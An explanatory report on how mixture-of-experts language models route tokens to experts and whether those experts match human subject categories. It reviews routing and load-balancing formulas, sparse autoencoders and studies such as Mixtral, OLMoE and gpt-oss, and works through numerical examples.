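# Human subject categories and the internal division of labour in AI models

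## How a mixture-of-experts model divides its work

A mixture of experts is a neural network that contains many smaller networks and runs only a few of them on any one piece of input. The idea dates from around 1990. Large language models now use it mostly to reduce computing costs. A model with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can store more, but running all of them on every word is expensive. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them at a time, about 3%, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026).

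A mixture-of-experts model contains small networks called experts. Engineers don't assign work to each expert; the division develops during training and may not match the categories a person would choose. This matters to anyone who hopes to understand or supervise a model by looking at which experts are active, because an expert that handles only biology is easier to interpret than one that handles half of biology, some tax law and the word "of".

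### One token through one layer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. In gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in 2025, the list has 2,880 numbers. Each layer first mixes in information from the surrounding text, then passes each token separately through another network. In an ordinary model, this is one large network that every token uses. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with a set of smaller networks and a router, a learned component that picks a few of those networks for each token.

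Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the router's calculation as

g = Ph

where h is the hidden state, P is a grid of learned numbers with one row for each expert, and g is the resulting list of scores. To get an expert's score, multiply h by that expert's row, entry by entry, and add up. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest. It then turns the scores into weights wᵢ, and its output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

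y = Σ wᵢ Eᵢ(h)

with Eᵢ(h) standing for the output of expert i.

In a toy layer with four experts and k = 2, suppose the hidden state is h = (2, 1) and the rows of P are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 1). The scores are then 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, so only experts 1 and 2 process the token. Their weights usually come from the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides it by the sum for both experts. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 produces (1, 3) and expert 2 produces (−1, 1), the layer's output is 0.73 × (1, 3) + 0.27 × (−1, 1), or roughly (0.46, 2.46). The model adds this to the hidden state and moves on to the next layer.

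The toy layer computes its weights over only the two chosen experts, as the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) specifies for OpenAI's models. Other models compute weights over all the experts before discarding the rest. With the same scores, the two chosen experts would then have weights of 0.61 and 0.22, in the same ratio as before. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores.

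Real layers are much bigger than the toy example. The smaller gpt-oss model has 32 experts in each layer and the larger one has 128, and both use 4 per token. Kimi K2 uses 8 out of 384. Every layer has its own router and its own experts, so expert 7 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 7 in the next. Because experts work in groups, a layer can treat a token in many more ways than it has experts. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts out of 32.

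### Load balancing and the training objective

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert learns only from the tokens it processes, so one that starts slightly ahead gets more tokens, improves faster and then gets even more, while the others barely train. Uneven routing also slows the model, because large models spread their experts over many chips and a layer cannot finish until its busiest chip does.

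Load balancing is the pressure that developers add to even this out. Its usual form is a penalty, which Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, a paper on a model of that name, include in their training objective. With n experts, and in slightly changed notation, the penalty is

n × Σ fᵢ qᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and qᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to that expert. Take four experts again, with one expert per token to keep the sums simple. If each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and a quarter of the probability, the penalty is 4 × (4 × 1/16) = 1. If two experts share everything equally it is 2, and if one expert takes everything it is 4. Training pushes the number down, which means pushing the router towards even use.

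Another method drops the penalty and gives each expert a bias, a number that the layer adds to the expert's score before selecting experts. Training gradually lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of idle ones. Suppose expert 1 in the toy layer has received so many tokens that its bias has fallen to −1.6. Its score of 2.0 then counts as 0.4, less than expert 3's 0.5, so the same token now goes to experts 2 and 3. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes both methods and warns that a strong penalty can harm the model's main task where it conflicts with specialisation.

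The full training objective for EMO's ordinary counterpart has three terms: the error in predicting the next token, the balancing penalty, and a small penalty that keeps the router's scores within a workable range. None of these terms refers to subjects or requires subject labels on the training text. If an expert ends up handling biology, or commas, it is because giving that material to one expert improved prediction without raising the balancing penalty too much.

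### What the word "expert" suggests

An expert is usually a person who knows a subject, so readers may picture a mixture-of-experts model as a university with departments. Early results partly supported this picture. Around 1990, Hampshire and Waibel built a speech recogniser with six experts and trained it on the voices of six Japanese speakers. Five of the speakers each ended up with their own expert. The system handled the sixth speaker, a man, by blending the experts for the other three men.

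Even if 3% of the parameters are enough for a given token, those parameters need not specialise in the subject of the text, such as medicine. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) distinguishes two claims about specialisation. One is that experts specialise in parts of the data or in types of computation, and that this is why the design works. The other is that each expert specialises in a single coherent domain, such as medical text or the translation of Romance languages. The first can be true without the second, because an expert that processes only prepositions is highly specialised, but not in a domain of this kind.

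### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is one of the numbers that an expert computes on the way from its input to its output. Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing, and researchers call these polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the illustrative case of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

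The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in the model's internal numbers that is active on a recognisable kind of input, such as text in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and collaborators gave small networks five artificial features to represent in two dimensions, and varied how often each one occurred. When the features were rare enough, the networks stored more than two of them. Only two directions can be at right angles to each other in two dimensions, so the stored features interfered with each other somewhat.

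Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features stored in a single number. Suppose the number is +1 for a text in French, −1 for a text that mentions a dog, and 0 for a text that does neither. Reading a positive value as "French" and a negative one as "dog" works except when a French text mentions a dog, because the two then cancel to 0. If each feature appears in one text out of a hundred, independently of the other, this happens in one text out of ten thousand. But a linear rule, which can only rescale and shift the number, recovers at most half the variation in either feature, however rare the two are. A linear test can therefore give a weak result for a feature that the model stores quite well.

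A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the two neurons that carry them. Both neurons then respond to both features. But the features do not overlap, and rotating the axes to align with the features separates them perfectly.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the packing. It is a separate network that researchers train on a model's hidden states or layer outputs, and it has two steps:

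z = σ(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first step turns h into z, a list of feature strengths that is much longer than h but in which the function σ sets almost all the entries to zero. The second step approximately rebuilds h from z, using the columns of D as the feature directions, and the result is ĥ. Training adjusts U, D, b and c so that ĥ is close to h while z stays sparse. *Position* (2025), which argues for using the method to discover unknown concepts, gives the intuition that the text of the internet covers a vast number of concepts, but a single sentence contains few of them.

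For example, three features in a plane could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced at equal angles like the spokes of a wheel. An observer can learn little from a hidden state of (−1, 1.73). A sparse autoencoder that has learned the three directions rewrites it as feature 2 at strength 2, with the other two features at zero. For the smaller gpt-oss model, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde used autoencoders with 131,072 features and sparsity settings of 64 or 128 active features per token.

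Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses that total, and the features it returns are estimates. Shi and colleagues review the known errors in these estimates. An autoencoder can split one feature of the model into several narrower ones, and two autoencoders trained on the same model can return different features. So if a model appears to have "Java" and "Python" where a person would have "programming", the difference may partly reflect the size of the autoencoder.

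### Five relations between a model's parts and human categories

A human ontology is the set of categories people use to divide a field, such as school subjects for knowledge, or memory and attention for the mind. People have several for the same material. WebOrganizer, a collection of web documents that researchers use to test experts, has 24 domains, while the grouping of exam questions that the EMO team used has 16. Grammar is also a human ontology, and it divides text in a completely different way from both.

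A part of a model, whether an expert, a neuron or a feature, can relate to a human category in at least five ways. This classification is the report's own, and the field has no standard one.

In a *matching split*, a part of the model handles one human category and little else. One expert in OLMoE, a small open model, comes close. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that it works mostly in legal and patent documents, where it makes words such as "patents" and "inventor" more likely to come next.

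In a *finer split*, a part of the model handles only a piece of one category, such as Java within programming. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert in another model, Qwen3, that responds to the administrative geography of Iran, including its provinces, counties and districts. No university has a department for that subject, but it would clearly fit within an existing one.

In a *cross-cutting split*, the part handles something found in every subject. In the ordinary mixture of experts that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison with EMO, tokens with similar routing formed groups such as prepositions or definite articles, and the tokens of a single document were scattered over many such groups. A biology textbook and a rental contract both contain "of" and "the". This is a clear divergence from school subjects, though it is nearly a matching split when compared with grammatical categories.

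A *bundle* is a part that handles several unrelated things. Lasy and colleagues report an expert that is active both on preprocessor directives in C and C++ (instructions in source code for the compiler's first stage) and on spices and herbs. Each half is easy to name, but an observer may find only one, label the expert and stop looking.

The remaining case is the *unnamed category*, where a part handles something coherent that people have no ready word for. Clear examples are hard to find, partly because describing one goes some way toward naming it. One candidate comes from work on counting, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, in which a model represents a running count of characters along a curve. A sparse autoencoder can use only straight directions, so it splits the curve into pieces, and each resulting feature covers a range of the count that is coherent but has no name in English.

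The border between the last two kinds is uncertain. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens because their content is alike or because they need the same computation next. If it is the computation, spices and preprocessor directives may share a property that nobody has noticed, which would make the apparent bundle an unnamed category. A list of the inputs that activate an expert is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

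How often a model's divisions diverge from human subject categories depends on the kind of divergence being counted. Someone who counts only matching splits as agreement will report far more divergence than someone who also accepts finer ones. There is a case for accepting finer splits, because the experts for Java, Python and other languages together cover programming. Experts for prepositions and articles can't be combined into biology in the same way. The human label for a bundle is correct but incomplete. Unnamed categories are the hardest to count, because a study that scores a model's parts against a fixed list of human labels will record them as noise or as a poor fit to one of those labels.

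## Counting which experts handle which subjects

The oldest way to find out whether experts specialise by subject is to count how often the model uses each one for each subject. Researchers run text that already has subject labels through the model and record which experts the router picks for each token in each layer. A token takes the label of its document, so every "the" in a biology paper counts as biology. They then have a table for each layer, with one row per expert and one column per subject.

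Raw counts mislead because subjects differ in size. If half the test text comes from web pages, about half of a typical expert's tokens will too. Lasy and colleagues correct for this with a ratio:

p(subject | expert) / p(subject)

The ratio is the subject's share of the expert's tokens divided by the subject's share of all tokens in the test text. A ratio of 1 means the expert receives the subject at the same rate as it occurs in the text, and a ratio of 3 means three times that rate.

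Many studies report the reverse quantity, the fraction of a subject's tokens that go to the expert. Dividing this by the expert's fraction of all tokens gives the same ratio, by Bayes' rule. An expert can receive at most all of a subject's tokens, so the ratio can't exceed n/k in a perfectly balanced layer that uses k of its n experts per token. This limit is 32/4 = 8 for the smaller gpt-oss model and 384/8 = 48 for Kimi K2. A model with only a few large experts will therefore have low ratios even if its router sorts tokens by subject as strictly as possible.

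### What a common word can hide

Suppose the test text has 100,000 tokens, 10,000 of them from biology. One expert receives common words such as "of" and "the" from all subjects alike, plus a few specialist biological terms.

| Tokens sent to the expert | From biology | From other subjects | Biology's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Biological terms | 200 | 50 | 80% | 8.0 |
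| All tokens | 1,200 | 9,050 | 11.7% | 1.2 |

A standard count gives only the last row. Biology supplies 80% of the specialist terms the expert receives, but most readers would take a ratio of 1.2 to mean that the expert has little to do with biology. The ratio is close to 1 because common words outnumber the specialist terms by 40 to 1. Counting each word separately would reveal the preference, but a model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, and someone would have to decide which of them belong together.

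### From punctuation to Mixtral

The first experts that researchers could name in large language models mostly handled grammar. Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, examined a model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. In the encoder they found experts for punctuation, verbs, proper names, numbers, and articles and conjunctions. They found no meaningful specialisation in the decoder, and most language models today consist of a decoder alone. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, describe the specialisation of some of these encoder experts as shallow. *ST-MoE* lists example tokens for selected experts, so readers can't tell from the list how common such experts are.

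*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports a direct test of whether experts specialise by subject. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, has 32 layers, each of which has 8 experts and uses 2 per token. The team ran it on parts of the Pile, a large text collection divided by source, and plotted the share of each part's tokens that went to each expert in the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer. Scientific papers from arXiv, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers had very similar distributions in all three layers. Only a set of mathematics problems differed slightly, which the team attributed to the dataset's artificial text.

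The patterns that did appear seemed to follow syntax more than subject. The pieces of a word such as "self" in Python often went to the same expert, as did the indentation in code. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. Random routing would give two consecutive tokens the same first-choice expert 12.5% of the time. In the first layer the figure was about 14%, but in the middle layer it ranged from 23.6% for Wikipedia to 28.4% for the mathematics problems. This is weak evidence that experts specialise by subject, because neighbouring tokens have much else in common, and repeats were about as frequent in philosophy as in biology.

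In *OpenMoE*, published a month later, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 32 experts per layer and examined routing mainly in the third mixture-of-experts layer. Books, code, web pages and scientific papers spread almost evenly over the experts, as did four programming languages. Human languages separated more clearly: Chinese in both simplified and traditional script went more often to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean to expert 14.

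The experts divided most clearly by individual token. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led", and "an" did so whether it was a word or the start of "another". Xue and colleagues call this context-independent specialisation. Expert 31 received "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30 received "have", "has" and "had".

Their expert 21 illustrates the opposite error to the one in the table above. It received more than its share of code and mathematics, so a count by subject would classify it as a technical specialist. But its top tokens included the equals sign and the line break, which are more frequent in such text. The effect can be large. Suppose code makes up 10% of a corpus, and the equals sign is one token in 20 in code but one in 1,000 elsewhere. An expert that receives every equals sign and nothing else would get 85% of its tokens from code,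 giving it a ratio of 8.5.

These assignments settled early in training and were hard to change. When the team cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to 20% and changed the training objective, tokens kept going to the same experts. Xue and colleagues suggest that once an expert has adapted to a token, sending the token elsewhere raises the prediction error, so training restores the original assignment.

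### Models with stronger subject differences

In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found much larger differences in a model with 64 experts per layer, 8 of them active per token. They measured the fraction of each domain's tokens that went to each expert, which would be 12.5% by chance. Many experts were far above or below that for arXiv papers and GitHub code, and one expert in the first layer received nearly all the arXiv tokens. The model used its experts much more evenly on C4, a general collection of web pages. The same measurement on Mixtral gave values close to chance for every domain and layer.

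The share of a subject's tokens that go to an expert doesn't show what else the expert handles, so even "nearly all" doesn't mean that the expert's work matches the subject. Suppose arXiv makes up 2% of the text and the expert handles 12.5% of all tokens. Even if the expert receives every arXiv token, these make up only 16% of its load.

The OLMoE paper also lists the words that experts in layer 7 handled. One mainly handled religious words such as "God", "Jesus" and "Quran", another family terms, and a third place names. Text from GitHub and arXiv was often sent to the same experts in this layer. One of these experts seems to specialise in measurements, with tokens such as "sq" and "GHz", which occur in scientific papers and probably in code that does related calculations. The count by domain had found a real pattern, but the domain labels described it poorly.

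The size of such differences also depends on load balancing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two 16-billion-parameter test models, both much smaller than DeepSeek-V3. One used a balancing penalty and the other used the bias method. On three domains from the Pile, expert loads varied more by domain in the model that used the bias method.

The difference arises because the methods balance different amounts of text at once. A penalty that applies to each sequence separately pushes the router to spread even a single biology article over all the experts. Balancing over a batch, a large group of sequences that the model trains on together, lets biology go to a few experts as long as other texts in the batch occupy the rest. This did not make predictions worse. In models with a billion parameters, the validation error was 2.258 with the penalty on each sequence and 2.253 with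 either form of balancing over the batch.

In 2026, Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral count on the smaller gpt-oss model, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. In all three layers they checked, most ratios were close to 1. If each part had its own experts, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be near the ceiling. Some experts did have much higher ratios for GitHub or arXiv. A paper that showed only those experts would give readers the opposite impression of the model from one that plotted the whole layer.

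### The Standing Committee study

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that in each layer, a small group of experts, which they call a Standing Committee, does most of the processing whatever the subject. They tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law.

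For each question, they recorded the router's weights at the last token, averaged them within each domain, and listed the k experts with the highest averages. They then compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight that share seven experts have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78. The mean across domains was 0.87 in all three models, so two domains typically shared seven or eight of their top eight experts in OLMoE. The lowest value was 0.53, in Qwen3.

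An expert qualified for the committee if it was on the list in more than 80% of domains, with a high and steady rank. Committees had one to five members. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5% of the routing weight, while in layer 8 of OLMoE two experts received 29.7%. This is a cross-cutting split, in the terms used earlier. A case study linked the committees to words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" across domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many other experts.

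Measuring routing at the last token weakens the general claim. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same way whatever the subject, and if these did, the overlap may reflect the exam format. A router could send every technical term in the question to a different expert for each subject and still send the final token to the same experts. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead averages over whole passages, because routing varies so much from one token to the next.

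The study's figures for concentration also need a baseline. Wang, Xu and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts have equal weight and approaches 1 when one expert has all the weight. They report that the coefficient rises with the number of experts and conclude that larger pools strengthen the dominance of a few. But if the same k experts out of n share the weight equally on every question, the coefficient is 1 − k/n, which rises with n even when k stays the same.

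| Model | Experts per token | 1 − k/n | Reported Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The reported values are only slightly higher, and the rise from OLMoE to Qwen3 is no larger than the arithmetic predicts. The values suggest that much the same experts process the last token of different questions. They don't show that those experts dominate the rest of the text, and OLMoE uses its experts fairly evenly on web pages, which suggests otherwise.

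Committee membership also depended on the settings. When Wang, Xu and colleagues reduced k from 8 to 6 in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained. They acknowledge that they never switched committee members off to test the effect. Their evidence supports a shared core of experts for the framing of exam questions, which is much less than the title suggests.

### Grammar, meaning and layer depth

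If routing largely ignores subjects, it may follow grammar instead. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested six models on 5,000 English sentences with a grammatical label for every word. For each part of speech, they calculated the share of tokens that went to the k experts handling the most of them. With even routing, this share would be 12.5% in OLMoE and 25% in Mixtral, but it averaged 49% and 50%. In one layer of another model, Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handled 85% of the punctuation. So Mixtral, which barely separates biology from philosophy, appears to separate nouns from verbs. However, the comparison with even routing can overstate this separation, since an expert that handles a large share of all tokens would raise the score for every part of speech.

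The same team trained a small network to guess a token's part of speech from the experts it had passed through. Depending on the model, the network was right 75% to 89% of the time. Simply guessing the most common part of speech for each word form is right 91% of the time. A token's route through the experts may therefore contain little grammatical information beyond which word it is, which would fit OpenMoE's result.

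A word's meaning also affects which experts the router chooses, so the word's identity can't be the whole explanation. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and five others with pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, like the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. A router that used only the word's identity would treat both kinds of pair alike, but in every model the two sentences shared fewer experts when the senses differed (p < 0.001). The gap was largest in the middle layers. This is not evidence for subject experts, because the difference between two senses of "bank" is much finer than the difference between economics and geography.

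A second result supports the role of the middle layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) compares the experts chosen for different tokens when a model continues the same piece of code in several ways. The overlap between these sets of experts, measured by Jaccard similarity, was about 0.09 in the first layer and 0.223 in layer 14, where it was 14 times the level expected at random. Context thus evidently has more effect on the choice of experts in the middle of the model. The paper suggests that OpenMoE missed this because it didn't analyse layers separately, although Xue and colleagues say they saw no significant differences between layers.

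Newer models may also depend less on word identity. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict which experts gpt-oss would choose from the current token alone. The predictions' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.47 in layer 4 but only 0.30 in layer 12, where adding the previous token raised it to 0.36. In layer 11 of OLMoE, the token alone gave 0.56. Predictions from sparse autoencoder features, which also reflect context, reached 0.73 and 0.74 in the same two middle layers.

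The effect of depth is clearest when models process different languages. Bandarkar and colleagues gave four models the same passages in English and 12 other languages, so any differences in routing should come from the language rather than the subject. Routing differed greatly between languages in the first and last layers, but in the middle layers the models used much the same experts. This pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, it appeared for French and Chinese but not for most of the other languages.

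Models tended to understand a language better when they routed it more like English. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between reading-comprehension scores and distance from English routing was between −0.80 and −0.95. For Bambara, which the models barely understand, the distance stayed large throughout.

Bandarkar and colleagues also compared mathematical and medical text with general English text. The differences between subjects were largest in the middle layers, the reverse of the earlier pattern, though the effect was weaker than for languages. Counts in the first or last layer are therefore likely to reflect language and surface form, and the middle layers are a better place to look for subjects. The choice of layer can't explain all the negative results, since the Mixtral and gpt-oss counts both included middle layers.

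### Why the counts disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the labels. The Pile is divided by source, and sources differ in more than subject. Nearly all arXiv papers, whether in physics, mathematics or computer science, use the notation of LaTeX, a typesetting system. GitHub is full of indentation and brackets. OLMoE's largest effects were for these two sources, so format may explain those effects as much as content does. PubMed abstracts and philosophy papers are both mostly ordinary prose, and Mixtral routed them to experts in almost the same way.

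Broad labels also hide finer splits. Qwen3's expert for the administrative geography of Iran would not stand out in a category as broad as "web pages". Lasy and colleagues accept that the experts' real domains might cut across the Pile's divisions, in which case a ratio near 1 is weak evidence of whether those domains are coherent.

Studies also differ in what they count. Mixtral's main analysis counts a token's first-choice and second-choice experts equally, while the Standing Committee study uses the router's weights. In the toy layer described earlier, two selected experts had weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but a simple count would record one selection for each. The weight doesn't fully measure contribution either, because an expert with a large weight can produce a small output. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) measures how much each expert adds to a feature in the layer's output, and Herbst and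 colleagues distinguish the tokens an expert receives from the words it makes more likely.

The models also differ. The OpenMoE and OLMoE teams both suspect that Mixtral specialises weakly because its developers built it from Mistral 7B, an ordinary "dense" model without separate experts. In this method, called upcycling, every expert starts as a copy of the same trained network. If all eight can already handle biology equally well, sending biology text to one in particular brings little benefit. OpenMoE's comparison with DeepSeek-MoE fits this explanation. DeepSeek-MoE was trained from scratch and, like OpenMoE, sent tokens to fixed experts regardless of context, whereas Mixtral did not.

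*Drop-Upcycling* (2025) offers a more direct test, using models made by copying a dense network and then resetting part of each copy to random values. When half of each copy was reset, some experts specialised in Japanese, English or code, as in a model trained from scratch. Plain copying led to less balanced use of the experts and no comparable specialisation. This supports the explanation for Mixtral, but only for broad differences of language and format. Mixtral's small number of experts is another possible cause, since its ratios can't exceed 4 if its experts are used equally often.

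The effect of load balancing is harder to assess. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their load-balancing penalty limited specialisation, and DeepSeek's comparison suggests a similar effect. But in *Drop-Upcycling*, the specialised patterns appeared under both balancing strategies the researchers tried. DeepSeek and *Drop-Upcycling* did not compare the same strategies, so both results could be right.

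The stage of training may also matter. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of OLMoE's routing decisions already matched those of the final model, and after 40%, up to about 80% did. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, introduces a Semantic Specialization Index, which uses sparse autoencoder features instead of subject labels. The index rises and falls during training, and it doesn't keep rising as the model gets better at predicting text. A difference between two models may therefore partly reflect when their developers stopped training, and better models won't necessarily have more specialised experts.

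### What a count can say about divergence

Counting works best for testing whether a model divides work among its experts along the same lines as human subjects. If each subject had its own experts, the ratios would vary widely, and a count over a whole layer would be hard to misread. The Mixtral and gpt-oss results are good evidence that most experts in those models don't correspond to the parts of the Pile. The OLMoE results are less clear, because its experts do respond to domains but may also handle plenty of other text.

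A ratio near 1 is much less informative about what an expert does. An expert for prepositions would have that ratio for every subject, but so would an expert that handled plant names, tax terms and Java import statements, if the three happened to balance out. High ratios are ambiguous too, since an expert for Java and an expert for the equals sign would both have them on GitHub text.

Counting also can't show that a model needs the experts it selects. That requires an intervention. Bandarkar and colleagues identified middle-layer experts that the models often used for mathematics or medicine in English, then made the router more likely to choose them when the questions were in other languages. Scores typically rose by 1 to 2%, and in one case accuracy on mathematics problems in Bengali rose from 0.776 to 0.824. Interventions in other layers made performance worse. The affected experts were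 a small minority, but this is better evidence than any ratio that they matter for a subject.

Finally, most counts treat experts one at a time, although a layer combines several for each token. Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. Half of the biology tokens go to experts 1 and 2, and the other half to experts 3 and 4. Half of the law tokens go to experts 1 and 3, and the other half to experts 2 and 4. Every expert then receives half of each subject's tokens, so every ratio is 1. Yet anyone who knew which pair had processed a token could always tell its subject.

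## Why routers do not sort by subject

The lack of subject labels in training can't fully explain the counts, because training has no labels for prepositions either, yet some experts handle little else. Something must make words, grammar and language easier for a router to sort by than subjects such as biology or law. Researchers have looked for the cause in the hidden states that the router takes as input, in load balancing, and in the small number of experts relative to topics.

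### Similar hidden states get similar scores

The router's calculation, g = Ph, is linear, so the difference between two tokens' scores depends only on the difference between their hidden states:

Phᵢ − Phⱼ = P(hᵢ − hⱼ)

Wang and colleagues, in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, turn this into a bound:

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

Double bars around a list of numbers mean its length, and around a grid they mean the most the grid can stretch any list. Π keeps the part of a hidden state that lies along the main directions of the data, and I − Π keeps the rest. The proof splits the difference between the hidden states into these two parts and uses the fact that the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 1,200 of the 2,048 directions covered nearly all the difference, so the last term was negligible. The gap between two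 tokens' scores is then at most the gap between their hidden states multiplied by how strongly the router responds to the main directions.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is high for prepositions, and the second is positive in biology texts and negative in legal ones. The layer has two experts, with router rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and sends each token to one of them.

| Token | Hidden state | Scores | Expert chosen |
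|---|---|---|---|
| "of" in a biology article | (3, 2) | 3, −3 | 1 |
| "of" in another biology article | (2.9, 2.1) | 2.9, −2.9 | 1 |
| "of" in a contract | (3, −2) | 3, −3 | 1 |
| "enzyme" in a biology article | (−3, 2) | −3, 3 | 2 |

The first two hidden states are 0.14 apart. This router can stretch a difference by at most 1.41, so their scores can be at most 0.2 apart, and they are 0.14 apart. The hidden state of the "of" in the contract is 4 away from that of the first token, yet the two tokens have identical scores. Tokens with the same scores can therefore have very different hidden states, if those states differ in a direction that doesn't affect the scores. In the smaller gpt-oss model, the router turns 2,880 numbers into 32 scores, which leaves at least 2,848 independent directions with no effect on any score, so a hidden state can contain the subject of a text without the router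 using it.

Wang and colleagues checked this on pairs of tokens from 16 web texts, in the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, but pairs with different hidden states sometimes had similar scores too. In their abstract, they say that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but these results support only sufficiency.

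However, the bound applies to scores, and the layer selects experts by rank. In the example, (0.01, 2) and (−0.01, 2) are almost the same hidden state but go to different experts. Near-ties are common in real models. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 main directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but more than 40% of tokens got a different expert at lower ranks such as the sixth.

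The experts don't divide the hidden states into separate regions either. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) took the tokens that each expert received in six models and found the 128 directions in which those tokens varied most. The directions differed between experts about as much as they differed between neighbourhoods within a single expert's tokens. The router's choices still mattered, since a different set of experts with similar workloads typically left 28% more of the token's hidden state unexplained. The method subtracts each expert's average hidden state, so it would miss experts whose tokens vary in the same ways around different centres. But the result is evidence against each expert having its own set of directions.

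### Load balancing and what tokens share

The geometric account doesn't say which directions a router will use. Load balancing settles part of that, as a second result from Wang and colleagues shows. They write each hidden state as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is what all the tokens share and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i, with the ξᵢ averaging to zero. When scores are small, the softmax gives each of n experts a probability of about 1/n, plus 1/n times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. Averaged over all the tokens, the ξᵢ cancel out and only μ can make one expert busier than another. Perfect balance therefore requires μ to add the same amount to every expert's score. An equal addition changes neither the ranking nor the weights, so the shared direction no longer affects routing.

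For example, take two tokens, (5, 1) and (5, −1). If the two experts' rows are (1, 1) and (0, −1), expert 1 scores 6 and 4, expert 2 scores −1 and 1, and expert 1 gets both tokens. If the rows are (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), the shared 5 adds 2.5 to every score. Expert 1 gets the first token by 3.5 to 1.5, and expert 2 gets the second by the same margin.

The proof covers a router that training optimises only for balance, so a real router should show a weaker effect. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states of different tokens grow more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores don't, and the router responds less to the shared direction. Wang and colleagues found no such suppression in Moonlight and Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the load without a penalty. This comparison is weakened because both models also used a different training algorithm, Muon, and because the hidden states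 in Trinity-Mini didn't grow more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

Whether a balancing penalty stops the router from sorting by subject depends on whether it covers the subjects together or separately. Suppose the hidden states of biology texts average (5, 3) and those of legal texts average (5, −3). If the penalty covers both subjects together, the router only has to ignore their overall average, (5, 0), and can still use the second number to separate biology from law. If it covers each subject separately, the router has to ignore both (5, 3) and (5, −3), and therefore also the difference between them, (0, 6), which is what distinguishes biology from law.

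### How much text the penalty covers

In large training runs, the penalty often covered one subject at a time. Developers divide each batch among many chips, and each chip processes a micro-batch of only a few sequences, often from a single source. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open training software calculated the penalty within each micro-batch and then averaged the results.

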